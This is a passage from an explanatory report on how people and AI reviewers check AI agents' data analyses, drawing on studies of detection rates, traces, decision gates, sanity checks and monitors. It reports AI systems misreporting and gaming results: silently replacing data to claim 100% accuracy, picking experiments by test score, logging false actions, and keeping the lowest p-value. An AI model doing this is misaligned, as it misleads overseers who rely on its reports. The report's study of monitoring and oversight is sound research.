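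A lack of technical knowledge does not fully explain these failures. About 72% of the flaws that participants identified involved technical content, yet they missed some that required only marketing knowledge or common sense to spot. Virk and Liu conclude that people had trouble applying what they knew in an unfamiliar technical setting. Participants also made some mistaken objections. For example, one thought the AI should use more of the data for testing than for training. An organisation that counted only the valid objections would overestimate how much such a review helps.

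In the second survey, 18 people reviewed new analyses of the same kind. The researchers divided every description into clearly separated steps, and for half of each person's tasks they also listed two alternatives to each step. Eight of nine people noticed that the AI had tested only one price when they saw the steps alone, compared with four of nine when they also saw the alternatives. This was the only flaw for which the clearer layout made a substantial difference, and with so few people, even that difference could be due to chance.

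The alternatives had mixed effects. On four of the eight tasks, people who saw them found the most flaws, but those flaws weren't directly related to the alternatives. Virk and Liu suggest that seeing alternatives may have made people think harder in general. On three other tasks, people found more flaws when they didn't see the alternatives. Many of the alternatives were technical, such as a different measure of prediction error, and may have drawn attention away from simpler problems.

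### How people miss a silent defect

*Looks Fine to Me* studied at what point checking fails by recording what 36 people did as they worked with a coding agent. Each participant had the agent write six short Python functions. Two were correct, two failed a visible check, and two had a silent defect, meaning that they passed all the required checks but each broke one of the written requirements. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic behaviour.

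One function had to add up each gym member's charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled payments. The agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not have exposed this, but testing a member with a $50 charge and a $50 refund would have. The code would have returned a total of $50 instead of $0.

The study has usable results for 71 tasks with a silent defect. The researchers traced how far the participant got in each one.

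| Step | Tasks |
|---|---|
| All tasks with a silent defect | 71 |
| The participant checked more than the required tests | 65 |
| A check addressed a risk in the task's requirements | 40 |
| A check produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| The participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| The participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through these steps, which makes 28 out of 71, or 39%.

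In 29 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, participants did no targeted checking of their own. They relied on the required tests alone in six of these tasks. In the other 23, they added only generic checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. When participants saw evidence of the defect, they recognised it in 30 of 35 tasks. Deciding what to test was therefore harder than interpreting the result, although the participants who saw this evidence were probably better programmers to begin with.

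Professional data analysts may have the same difficulty. According to *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), Gu and colleagues watched 22 analysts check AI-generated analyses. The analysts started by checking what the AI had done, then checked whether the data made sense once something looked wrong. A silent defect gives no sign that anything is wrong, so an analyst who works in this order may never examine the data.

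### Signs that someone has checked properly

The participants' confidence gave little warning that the defect remained. In 34 of the 43 tasks where it did, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect but missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the task they got right. People who generally gave themselves high ratings were not more thorough than others. A manager would therefore learn little from comparing two analysts' answers about how carefully they had checked.

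Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Fixing a defect takes time, so this does not prove that slower checking works better. When participants fixed the defect, they also spent more of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Keystroke rates, cursor movements and smartwatch measurements did not distinguish successful checks from failed ones. An organisation that monitored how busy its reviewers were could therefore wrongly conclude that they were checking carefully.

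### Experience, feedback and visible failures

In *Looks Fine to Me*, better programmers fixed more defects. The six beginners fixed 17%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced ones 57%. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely used them. Only 13 people were outside the intermediate group, so these figures give at best a rough idea of how much programming skill helps.

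Participants did two rounds of three tasks and learned between rounds how their solutions had performed. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51%) in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks in the second round (over 91% did so in both), and their confidence hardly changed, but the share who recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%.

Feedback may have caused the improvement, but the study had no group that did both rounds without it, so practice is another possible explanation. People may also have learned from the feedback what kind of experiment they were in. After unexpectedly failing a task, one participant began to suspect "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly. An analyst at work would rarely have such a strong reason to suspect the next result.

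A visible failure might also make people more careful for a while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. If this held generally, one correct result would be enough to end the extra care. But the 9% comes from only six people, and over the whole experiment, participants did about equally well on silent defects before a visible failure (39%) and after one (40%).

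### Why no single detection rate carries over

In the studies of finished work, people caught from 15% of known errors in the reproduction trial to 60% in spreadsheet experiments. Much of this variation probably comes from differences between the errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 9 of 12 people fixed the code that ignored refunds, but only 1 of 12 fixed a function that combined overlapping gym classes. That function used "≤" where it needed "<", so it also merged back-to-back classes. The agent in the eye study made a similar mistake with an inequality, which suggests that such errors are not just invented for experiments.

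The overall rate of 39% is an average over six defects that the researchers chose and that appeared in roughly equal numbers. Suppose a hospital's agent makes only two kinds of error, one as hard to find as the timetable error (caught 8% of the time) and one as easy as the refund error (75%). If 80% of its errors are hard to find, reviewers will catch 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 75%, or about 21%. If 80% are easy, the same reviewers will catch about 62%.

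The studies also differ in what they can measure. Planted errors give an exact count of what people missed, but only for errors that someone thought to plant. The reproduction trial used real errors and randomly assigned participants, which allows a fair comparison between ways of working, but the number of other errors in the articles is unknown. Virk and Liu let people list any flaw they could find, which helps reveal blind spots but is a poor way to estimate how often people catch errors. *Looks Fine to Me* can locate the step at which checking failed, but its tasks were short Python functions, not statistical analyses. Each task came with written requirements, and participants could work out the right answer to a small example by hand, which the hospital's analyst can't do for the AUC of a readmission model.

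People might catch more or fewer errors in their ordinary work than in experiments. Participants in experiments usually know that they should look for errors, and the errors are common. A hospital analyst who has seen months of good results has less reason to look. But some participants in *Looks Fine to Me* put in less effort because the tasks did not seem important, and Virk and Liu think that marketers might notice more in their own line of business. The analyst also knows her own hospital, whereas the teams in the reproduction trial had to learn about an unfamiliar study in a day.

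These rates do not apply to results that someone selected from many defensible analyses, such as the opposing findings on immigration that expert reviewers passed.

Detection rates also go out of date when the AI changes. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, argue that a limitation measured on one model is evidence about that model on that date. The same is true of how often people catch a model's errors, even if the people don't change. Suppose an analyst catches 90% of an agent's 50 easy errors and 10% of its 50 hard ones, for a detection rate of 50%. A new version of the agent avoids 40 of the easy errors but none of the hard ones. She now catches 9 of the 10 easy errors and 5 of the 50 hard ones, so her detection rate falls to 23%. The number of errors she misses falls only from 50 to 46.

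## What the reviewer is shown

The share of errors an analyst catches also depends on what she is shown. The hospital's analyst might receive the agent's final report, a short summary of its steps, the final code, the data tables or the full trace, a record of the agent's messages, code, outputs and files. For each of these, the table gives a hypothetical error in the readmission project that she could see there but would probably miss in the others.

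| Material | Error | Why the other material hides it |
|---|---|---|
| Final report | The agent concludes that cancelling home nursing would reduce readmissions | The data and the model are sound, and only the conclusion goes beyond them |
| Summary of steps | The agent took a column called "prior" to mean stays in the past year, but it counts all earlier stays | The code refers to the column by name, and the values look plausible |
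| Final code | The agent filled blanks with an average that included the test patients | The finished table looks normal, and the report gives only the score |
| Data tables | The sodium column contains 999s | The code correctly averages whatever the column contains |
| Full trace | The agent tried fifty models on the test data and kept the best | The final code contains only the winning model |

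The trace usually includes the code and much of the other material, but a reviewer given only the trace would have to find the one line that matters among hundreds. Some errors appear in none of the five materials, such as the missing feature for help at home or the nineteen runs that her colleagues made in other sessions.

### An AI reviewer with and without the logs

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) measured how much a reviewer gains from logs and code. They tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which run machine learning experiments and write a paper about them without human help. They looked for four pitfalls: choosing easy benchmarks, leaking test data, reporting only flattering measures of performance, and running several experiments and reporting only the one with the best test result. The systems had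 to work out a hidden rule about sequences of coloured shapes, a task the researchers invented so that no language model could have seen it.

Neither system trained its models on the test data, but both sometimes replaced the data they were given with a smaller or invented set, and did not always disclose this in the paper. The researchers had deliberately mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test cases, so accuracy on the original data could hardly exceed 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97% in a fourth, and in all four it had cut down or replaced the data. When the paper left this out, a reader could not tell that the score came from different data.

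Both systems also favoured experiments with good test scores. The researchers took sets of five experiments and reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. The AI Scientist v2 then chose that experiment in 49% of trials, up from 0% with the original scores.

Luo and colleagues then asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to detect the pitfalls. For each pitfall, it judged 200 projects, half of which contained that pitfall, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

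| Pitfall | Correct with the paper alone | Correct with paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Flattering measures | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selecting the best test result | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

When the AI reviewer saw logs and code as well as the paper, it caught 83% of the projects with leakage, up from 47%, and its false alarm rate fell from 56% to 22%. Suppose 30% of projects leaked. By the review formula given earlier, 34% of the projects accepted from the papers alone would have leaks, which is more than the original 30% because the reviewer rejected sound papers more often than leaking ones. With logs and code, the share would fall to about 9%.

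These figures suggest that a paper often lacks the information needed to detect such faults, whether the reader is an AI or a human. But the reviewer tested was an AI, which can read a long log without getting tired, so a human given the logs might not improve as much. The AI reviewer also knew which pitfall to look for and had a list of warning signs. The researchers had planted the leaks by hand and altered the logs to match, and a real leak might leave less evidence in the logs.

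### Moving between code, explanations and data

In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, an early study of human reviewers, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) gave answers from OpenAI's Code Interpreter to the 22 analysts mentioned earlier. Eight of the ten analyses contained an error. The analysts could read the AI's explanation and its commented code, and could sort and filter both the original data and the table produced by each major step.

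The researchers recorded 52 attempts to check an analysis. In 44 of them, people followed the AI's procedure at some point, and in 41 they used the data to help with the check.

Participants found different errors in different material. When the AI listed the top-rated Nivea products, it missed those under the brand "Nivea Men". One participant discovered this by looking through the original table. In a task about hotels, the AI treated a column called "2021" as each hotel's rank that year, although the column only marked whether a hotel was on that year's list. Two participants noticed the mistake in the AI's written explanation. In a task about air fares, a participant saw unexpected departure times in an intermediate table and found the cause in the code.

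Using several kinds of material did not always help reviewers catch errors. In one task, the AI had to count how many items bought in November had been returned, and it counted units instead of distinct products. One participant went through the original data by hand, but used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the result should be. The result matched, so the participant accepted it. This check could show that the AI had done what it described, but not that it had interpreted the question correctly.

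Participants' backgrounds influenced where they looked. Software engineers tended to go to the code, while some people with a background in finance or large data sets started with the tables. One participant who had never used Python translated the AI's steps into SQL, a database language he knew. The hospital's analyst and a ward nurse might therefore need different views of the same model. Gu and colleagues did not compare detection rates between kinds of material, since every participant had all of it.

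### Splitting an analysis into editable steps

Another early approach was to make the AI's assumptions visible and let people change them. Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024) compared three systems in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*. One worked like ChatGPT and completed the whole analysis before the user could respond. "Stepwise" presented one step at a time, with its assumptions and code. "Phasewise" divided the whole task into assumptions about the columns, a plan and the code. In both Stepwise and Phasewise, users could edit each part, and the AI would redo whatever followed.

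All 18 participants regularly analysed data in Python, and the researchers told them that they were responsible for finding the AI's mistakes. Each did two tasks with each system. The researchers had altered the data so that the AI failed every task unless someone corrected it. For example, it might overlook extreme outliers in the number of votes for a television drama.

Participants felt more in control with the two new systems and found it easier to check and correct the AI. But they were not significantly faster or more successful. In 31 of 108 attempts, they declared the task complete while an error remained (13 with the chat system, 10 with Phasewise and 8 with Stepwise). Differences of that size could easily be due to chance. Feeling more in control is not evidence that participants did better, though a larger study might find a real benefit.

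The comments suggest that editable assumptions might help by prompting people to question them. One participant questioned assumptions that could be changed but tended to accept fixed ones. Thirteen people used a feature for asking about a piece of code, and one of them learned that an unfamiliar function replaced missing values with the word "Unknown". Some people avoided changing early assumptions because the AI would then regenerate the later steps and discard any corrections to them.

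Later tools divide the work in other ways. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes WaitGPT, which displays each data operation with the table before and after it. This could help the hospital's analyst notice a join that turns 10,000 rows into 120,000. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) tests interfaces that show people one or several routes an agent could take through the same analysis, and records what people believe before and after seeing the routes. A reviewer who sees several routes has some protection against a result that depends on one unusual choice.

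### Reading the trace

Practitioners now often delegate a whole task to an agent and return when it has finished. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people review such work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, used a web browser and could write code. It recorded its plan, screenshots, a description of each action and summaries of groups of actions.

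In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent had estimated the price for a child because it could not find the real one. Only three of those participants noticed, and none reached the correct answer. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, although the browser showed only two. Participants found the traces long and repetitive, and many checked only the final answer unless something looked odd.

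The second study tested three shorter ways of presenting finished work. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions, a written explanation linked its statements to screenshots, and a specification listed the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked explanation and 65% with the specification. Each format was tested on different tasks, so the ranking is only suggestive. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. But a reasonable step can still contain a mistake. In the readmission analysis, for example, it is reasonable to join admissions to blood tests, but the join could drop every patient without a test.

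The researchers then built a new interface that linked the specification to the full trace, with highlighted passages and screenshots. In the third study, each participant judged four answers with the new interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
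| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The accuracy gain was two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, and that the gain came from rejecting two fewer right answers. The time saved is also uncertain with so few participants. Confidence rose most when people accepted a wrong answer, which could make them less likely to check it again.

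The new interface may have raised confidence by showing a green tick beside each requirement listed as met. The researchers added these ticks by hand but based them on the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement that the agent had wrongly marked as met also got a tick. An analyst could face the same problem when the agent marks "no information from after discharge" as satisfied on a checklist.

Traces are difficult to review partly because most of their content has no bearing on the answer. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, examined 1,177 steps from 96 web tasks and judged that only about 25% were needed to verify the result. The rest were mostly navigation, failed attempts and abandoned searches. Their tool picks out the pages the agent relied on and reopens them with the same filters and search terms, so a user can change a filter and see what happens. The tool reduced time and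 effort on tasks that the 14 participants completed correctly. The comparison leaves out the tasks they got wrong, so it does not show whether the tool helped them catch more errors.

Removing steps that seem irrelevant also carries a risk in data analysis. A reviewer may not need to see an agent's failed attempts in a search for a flat, but abandoned models are evidence of whether the agent tried several analyses and reported only the result it preferred.

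### Errors that carry through a long session

A trace becomes harder to review when later answers depend on earlier ones. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) contains 68 data analysis sessions built from public notebooks, with 2,225 requests in total, about 33 per session. On average, a request depends on work from about 11 requests earlier. In a 36-request analysis of film markets, for example, the user asked in request 24 about the current top markets, but the answer required the scores from before a penalty the user had introduced earlier. An agent that mistakenly used the latest scores would still return a normal-looking table.

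The best of the five models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 48% of requests correctly on average. Accuracy across the models fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenths of a session. These models date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may do better. The way errors spread also matters for the reviewer, because the largest group were "cascade errors", in which the agent handled the current request correctly but used a wrong result from earlier.

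Suppose the hospital's agent defines a "stay" at request 3 and counts each transfer between wards as a new stay. At request 20 it correctly averages the number of stays per patient, and at request 30 it correctly compares that average between wards. The analyst could check the code for request 30 line by line and find no fault. She would have to trace the count back to request 3 to find the mistake. Correcting that one definition would then fix every answer that used it.

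Even rare errors accumulate over many steps, as they do in a chain of spreadsheet cells. If each of 30 steps has an independent 2% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 45%.

The agents also took fewer steps per request as sessions went on. Xu and colleagues suggest that the agents relied more on earlier results and did less checking. When the researchers cleared an agent's stored tables and variables partway through a session, later answers improved slightly if the session was going badly, probably because the agent had to rebuild its results, but got considerably worse if it was going well. A reviewer who doesn't know whether the stored results are right therefore can't assume that clearing them will help.

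Recording where each result came from can shorten the search. *LEDGER* (2026) turns a trace into a graph that links a reported finding to the plot, tables and source data behind it. In an example with hourly air-quality readings, the graph also showed where the agent had made an error and repaired it. For the hospital, such a graph could lead the analyst directly from the comparison of wards to the definition of a stay, but the analyst would still have to recognise that the definition was wrong.

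### The agent's account as evidence

Some parts of a trace deserve more trust than others. The agent writes some of it, including its plan, summaries and reasons for each step. Other software produces the rest, such as the number of rows a piece of code returned. If the agent writes that it kept all 10,000 stays but the program's output gives 9,400, the analyst should believe the output. The output can still omit relevant facts, because the agent decided what to print.

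The agent's own account is weak evidence that an analysis is correct. Zhang and colleagues note that a language model's explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The shopping-cart log was wrong about an event anyone could check in the browser, and statements about motives are harder to check. In the minimum-wage and immigration tests described earlier, researchers had to rerun agents hundreds of times to learn whether results had influenced the choice of analysis.

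The agent's account is more useful for finding errors than for ruling them out. The AI in Gu and colleagues' study gave participants a specific statement to compare with the data when it explained what it thought the "2021" column meant. The hospital's analyst can likewise treat a summary as a list of claims to test. She can check "blank sodium readings were replaced with 138", but "the data were cleaned appropriately" is too vague to help much. Testing the claims can expose a fault, but it won't show her what the agent omitted.

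A second AI reviewer may notice that a summary contradicts the code, but like the leakage checker described earlier, it lacks facts that nobody has given it.

### Evidence from outside the agent

*How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues, 2026) shows what people look for when they know their data well. The researchers observed ten biologists who used Claude Science, an Anthropic analysis system running on Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5, on their own tissue images. One common step was to draw a boundary around each cell, which a biologist can check by laying the boundaries over the original image.

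All ten said they would not trust a result without seeing an image or plot, even if they had a full explanation and the code. Four opened their data in napari, an image viewer they could control themselves. One suspected that the agent had removed background signal incorrectly, but found that the agent was right after comparing its output with the raw image and his own earlier result. Independent evidence can therefore prevent false alarms as well as expose errors.

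Participants had to work to get that evidence. Claude Science returned static pictures, and one biologist needed 24 minutes from the first failed attempt to get a working view in napari. Eight of the ten participants had trouble following what the agent was doing. Participants consulted the checks from the system's AI reviewer 18 times, and 13 of those times they only glanced at them.

The biologists also used facts that were in neither the code nor the images. One knew that an antibody had run out during the experiment, which confirmed that the agent was right to flag the signal from that channel. Another participant checked unusually large cells independently in napari but wrongly decided that they were natural for the tissue, when the agent had chosen an unsuitable method for drawing the cell boundaries. Hugie and colleagues did not assess whether the finished analyses were correct, so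 the study gives no detection rate.

The hospital's analyst needs similar evidence about the readmission model. She needs the original request to compare the model with what the nurses wanted rather than with the agent's restatement of it. She also needs direct access to the records, because a sample chosen by the agent could leave out the patients it mishandled. A count from the admissions office would reveal missing stays. The usage records mentioned earlier are also useful, as long as neither the agent nor her colleagues can edit them.

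She should also write down what she expects before she reads the agent's explanation. For a few patients, she can count the earlier stays from the hospital's records before opening the agent's table. If she reads the explanation first, she may count transfers between wards as stays, as the agent did, and get the same wrong number.

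## Where to place human decisions and automated checks

The hospital's analyst can't check everything herself. If she has two hours for an analysis in which the agent takes 120 steps, she can give each step one minute, or stop the work at three points and spend 40 minutes on each. She can also let the agent finish and spend the two hours on its final report, or write software that checks the work.

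### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Best case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every step | One step could do lasting harm, such as deleting records | Approval becomes routine, and many errors don't show in any single step |
| Decide at a few gates | The analyst can name the important choices beforehand | The agent makes other choices between the gates |
| Review only the end result | Someone can compare the result with a known answer | Dropped data and discarded analyses may leave no sign in the result |
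| Rely on automated checks that a human designs | A rule can state exactly what counts as an error | The checks find only errors that their designer anticipated |

A reviewer who spends a minute on each step can notice a command that would send patient records outside the hospital, but doesn't have time to work out whether a count of a patient's earlier stays includes transfers between wards. If the count is wrong, later steps that use it will still look normal.

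A decision gate is a fixed point at which a human must approve, change or stop the work. It gives the analyst time to think, but only about the choices presented to her. For example, she might approve a plan to add blood test results to the patient table, and the agent might then use an inner join, which drops every patient without a blood test.

Reviewing only the end result works well when a new version of software has to give the same answers as the old one, but badly when several answers are defensible. In Miao and colleagues' experiment with agents that had opposing beliefs, an AI reviewer passed the two sides' analyses at similar rates on all four questions, so someone who reviewed only the finished analyses would have had no reason to prefer either side's.

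Automated checks need human attention once, when someone designs them. A rule that the table must have one row per stay after every join, and the same number of stays as before, would catch both the patients lost in an inner join and the rows duplicated by a repeated match. It would work as well at step 90 as at step 3. But someone has to realize that planned chemotherapy doesn't belong in the outcome before anyone can write a rule to detect it.

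### An experiment with three gates

Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested a system that combined human gates with fixed code. A group of agents carried out a social science study from the research question to a draft paper. A language model proposed questions, criticised research designs and interpreted results, while prewritten R code built the data and computed the estimates. At three gates, a human decided which question to study, whether the design could support a causal claim, and whether to publish. The first two decisions came before the final estimates, so a welcome result could not influence them.

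The comparison system used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the same instructions for the reasoning tasks. But its model also wrote the code for the data and the estimates, and the work went from one stage to the next without a human decision. Of the experiment's 280 runs, 200 were in the main part, where each system did 25 runs on each of four data sets and three experts judged every run.

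| Share of runs | With gates and fixed code | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|
| The data could answer the question | 83% | 37% |
| The design could support a causal claim | 65% | 31% |
| The text matched the results | 78% | 29% |
| Counted as a failure | 16% | 72% |

The difference was largest on a register of households in Qing-dynasty China, where failures fell from 88% to 16%. A search of PubMed, a database of medical research, returned only two results for that register and thousands for each of the others. Zhu and colleagues suggest that constraints help most on data that is unlikely to have been in the model's training set, though this is based on one register and 50 runs. A hospital's own records would be data of that kind.

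The other 80 runs tested the gates and the fixed code separately on two of the data sets, with 20 runs in each group. The table shows the share that failed.

| | Human gates | No human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the model | 45% | 70% |

Removing either part seems to have raised the failure rate, and removing both raised it most. The groups are small, so the individual increases are uncertain. The rise from 20% to 35%, for example, is from four failures to seven, which could easily be due to chance.

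### Counting a stopped study as a success

The 16% figure depends on how Zhu and colleagues classified runs. They counted a run as a failure if the study it approved or carried forward had a critical defect, and as a success if the human refused to publish because of a flaw.

One example supports this rule. The system tried to estimate how a rural health insurance scheme in China affected inflammation by comparing rural and urban people before and after the scheme began. This comparison works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the scheme, and a test showed that their trends had differed before it began. Early drafts played down the problem. At the last gate, the human refused to publish the study, which kept it from misleading readers.

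But a gatekeeper who refused every study would have a failure rate of zero. The unconstrained system could not refuse a study, so every serious flaw counted against it. The first table allows a fairer comparison. With gates and fixed code, 35 of 100 designs could not support a causal claim, yet only 16 runs counted as failures. At least 19 runs with an inadequate design therefore counted as successes, presumably because a human stopped them. The constraints reduced the share of inadequate designs from 69% to 35%, a drop of about half, while the overall failure rate fell by more than three quarters.

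The number of sound studies is even less certain. At most 65 of the 100 constrained runs met all three criteria, because 35 failed the hardest one. If no run failed more than one criterion, only 26 met all three (100 − 17 − 35 − 22). The unconstrained system produced 28 studies without a critical defect. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the constraints kept bad studies from getting out, but the published totals do not establish that the constraints led to more good ones.

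The coding rule can't affect the two groups without gates, since nobody in them could stop a study. Between those groups, fixed code reduced failures from 14 of 20 runs to 7. This may be the experiment's clearest result, and it required no human decision during the run.

Zhu and colleagues also don't report how long the gatekeepers spent, what they read, whether two of them would have agreed, or how many sound studies they stopped. The detection rate and false-alarm rate in the review formula are therefore unknown, and a hospital that copied the three gates but put a hurried analyst in charge of them could get a very different result. The judges did not know which system had produced a study, but a record that ended with a human's refusal could only have come from one of the systems. All runs used a single model, and Zhu and colleagues expect the rates to differ for other models.

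### Testing an agent on data without a signal

An automated check can also test how an agent behaves when the right answer is known. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, developed such a test for yes-or-no questions. It has five steps:

1. Ask the agent the question and have it answer on a scale from 0, a strong no, to 100, a strong yes.
2. In a copy of the data, shuffle each column separately. Every value is still there, but it no longer belongs with the other values in its row, so any remaining relationship is due to chance. The agent should now stop answering yes.
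3. Make small changes that leave the relationships in the data intact. Add irrelevant columns, replace the column names with generic ones, swap the names around, or begin the question with a strong belief that the answer is yes or that it is no. The agent's answer should stay about the same.
4. Run the agent 100 times on the real data and 100 times on the shuffled data, using each of the five small changes 20 times in both.
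5. Compare the two sets of answers.

The comparison has two parts. The "Yes check" tests whether the average answer on the real data is reliably above 50. The "Overlap check" measures how much the answers on real data resemble those on shuffled data. If f and g are the two distributions of answers, then

overlap = ∫ min(f(x), g(x)) dx

An overlap of 0 means the two sets of answers are completely separate, and 1 means they are identical. Rewolinski and colleagues required an overlap below 0.2.

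They ran the test with OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex on 11 data sets from published research. The table gives four of the results.

| Question | Average answer, real data | Average answer, shuffled data | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do better-looking teachers get better ratings? | 69.9 | 7.2 | 0.00 | Both |
| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 53.5 | 29.8 | 0.10 | Both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher perform better? | 55.8 | 17.3 | 0.28 | Yes check only |
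| Does children's reliance on the majority vary with culture and age? | 34.5 | 31.9 | 0.84 | Neither |

Five of the 11 data sets passed both checks. On the other six, a "yes" would have been poorly supported. The agent's average answer was "no" on five of those six, and above 50 only on the school question. But single runs varied so much that each of the 11 data sets got a "yes" from at least one run. A practitioner who ran the agent once could have received a confident report in favour of any of them.

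The agent sometimes found a strong relationship even in shuffled data. In some of those runs it misunderstood statistical significance, and in others it tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value. Adding a supervising agent did not solve the problem. The supervisor read each analysis and estimated how often a rerun would give a more positive answer. The rank correlation between its estimates and the actual frequency was only 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is perfect.

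Close questions need more runs. Eight of the 11 classifications settled within about ten runs, but the mortgage question needed nearly all 100. The agents in the belief experiment cost $1.68 a run, and at that rate the full 200 runs would cost about $336.

An analysis can pass both checks and still be wrong, because a mistake in the data or the definition can recur in every run on the real data and disappear when the data are shuffled. Suppose the hospital asked whether its records can predict readmission. The count of follow-up calls would produce a stable "yes" on the real data and a "no" on the shuffled data, so the checks would miss the leak. They would also miss the error if the agent mistook a link between home nursing and readmission for an effect of the nursing. Shuffled columns also make the test easy to pass. When Rewolinski and colleagues replaced them with invented outcomes that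 contained a weak signal, explaining 1% of the variation, the mortgage data and one other data set no longer passed both checks.

### Monitors that point to the evidence

Fixed gates work only if someone can predict where the important choices will come. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied monitors that look for such choices in the agent's record and show them to the user. Their software groups the record by activity, putting each request together with the agent's action and its response, and links every item to its source. A language model then picks out decisions from these groups that the user should verify.

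Researchers added a review to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that started before the agent carried out a plan, after it departed from the plan, and before it reported results. They tested it on five tasks with a known problem, running each once with the review and once without. In one task, adding 80 extra samples to the training data raised a classifier's score from 86 to 90 correct answers out of 120. Without the review, the agent delivered the higher-scoring classifier. With the review, it traced the new samples, found that eight were altered copies of validation records, and kept the original classifier.

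In another task, the plan listed two measures of success but didn't specify which mattered more. Without the review, the agent chose one and explained its choice afterwards, but with the review it asked the user first. The review put a human decision where one was needed, without anyone having to know in advance that the plan was ambiguous. But five pairs of runs, on tasks chosen because they had faults, can only illustrate the method.

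Sun and colleagues ran a larger test of the monitors on 100 real coding sessions, half of which contained a decision the user should have heard about. With the grouped evidence, a monitor running on GLM-5.3 flagged 54% of the sessions with such a decision and 16% of those without. One running on GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% and 84%. The Luna monitor misses fewer problems, but its warnings are almost useless because it gives them nearly as often when nothing is wrong. A flag from GLM-5.3 multiplies the odds of a real problem by about 3.4 (0.54/0.16), and one from Luna by only 1.1.

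Grouping the evidence improved most of the scores, but the main difficulty remained. The monitors often failed to recognise relevant material that they already had, like the people who read past a "≤". They had that material in roughly 70% to 80% of the failures that the researchers traced in two tests on software projects, and in all of those traced in the test on real sessions.

### AI reviewers and the errors they share

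A hospital could also have an AI model review the finished analysis. Researchers have tested such reviewers mostly on scientific papers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 for about $0.30 a paper, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. People who review analyses are also weak at spotting omissions, so adding an AI reviewer may not solve that problem.

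GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on those ten papers, and Litvak did not determine how many were justified. Someone would have to sort through about 51 comments per paper. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, measured false alarms using clean copies of 30 papers in astrophysics and machine learning. Most of the 12 systems had a false-positive rate below 10%. How many of the 357 planted errors a system found depended heavily on its model. Given the same one-sentence request, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%.

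Letting the reviewer run code also seems to help. With the same detailed instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 found 79% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers when it could only read them, and 91% when it worked as an agent that could recalculate the numbers. A hospital loses this advantage if it sends its AI reviewer only the report.

Several AI reviewers are less independent than their number suggests. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that the errors of ten AI judges had an average correlation of 0.21. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation r, a standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent judges:

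n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

With n = 10 and r = 0.21, this is 10/2.89, or about 3.5 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind helps less and less, and even a thousand would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports higher correlations between models from the same developer and between more accurate models, so picking the two best models from one company is a poor way to get a second opinion.

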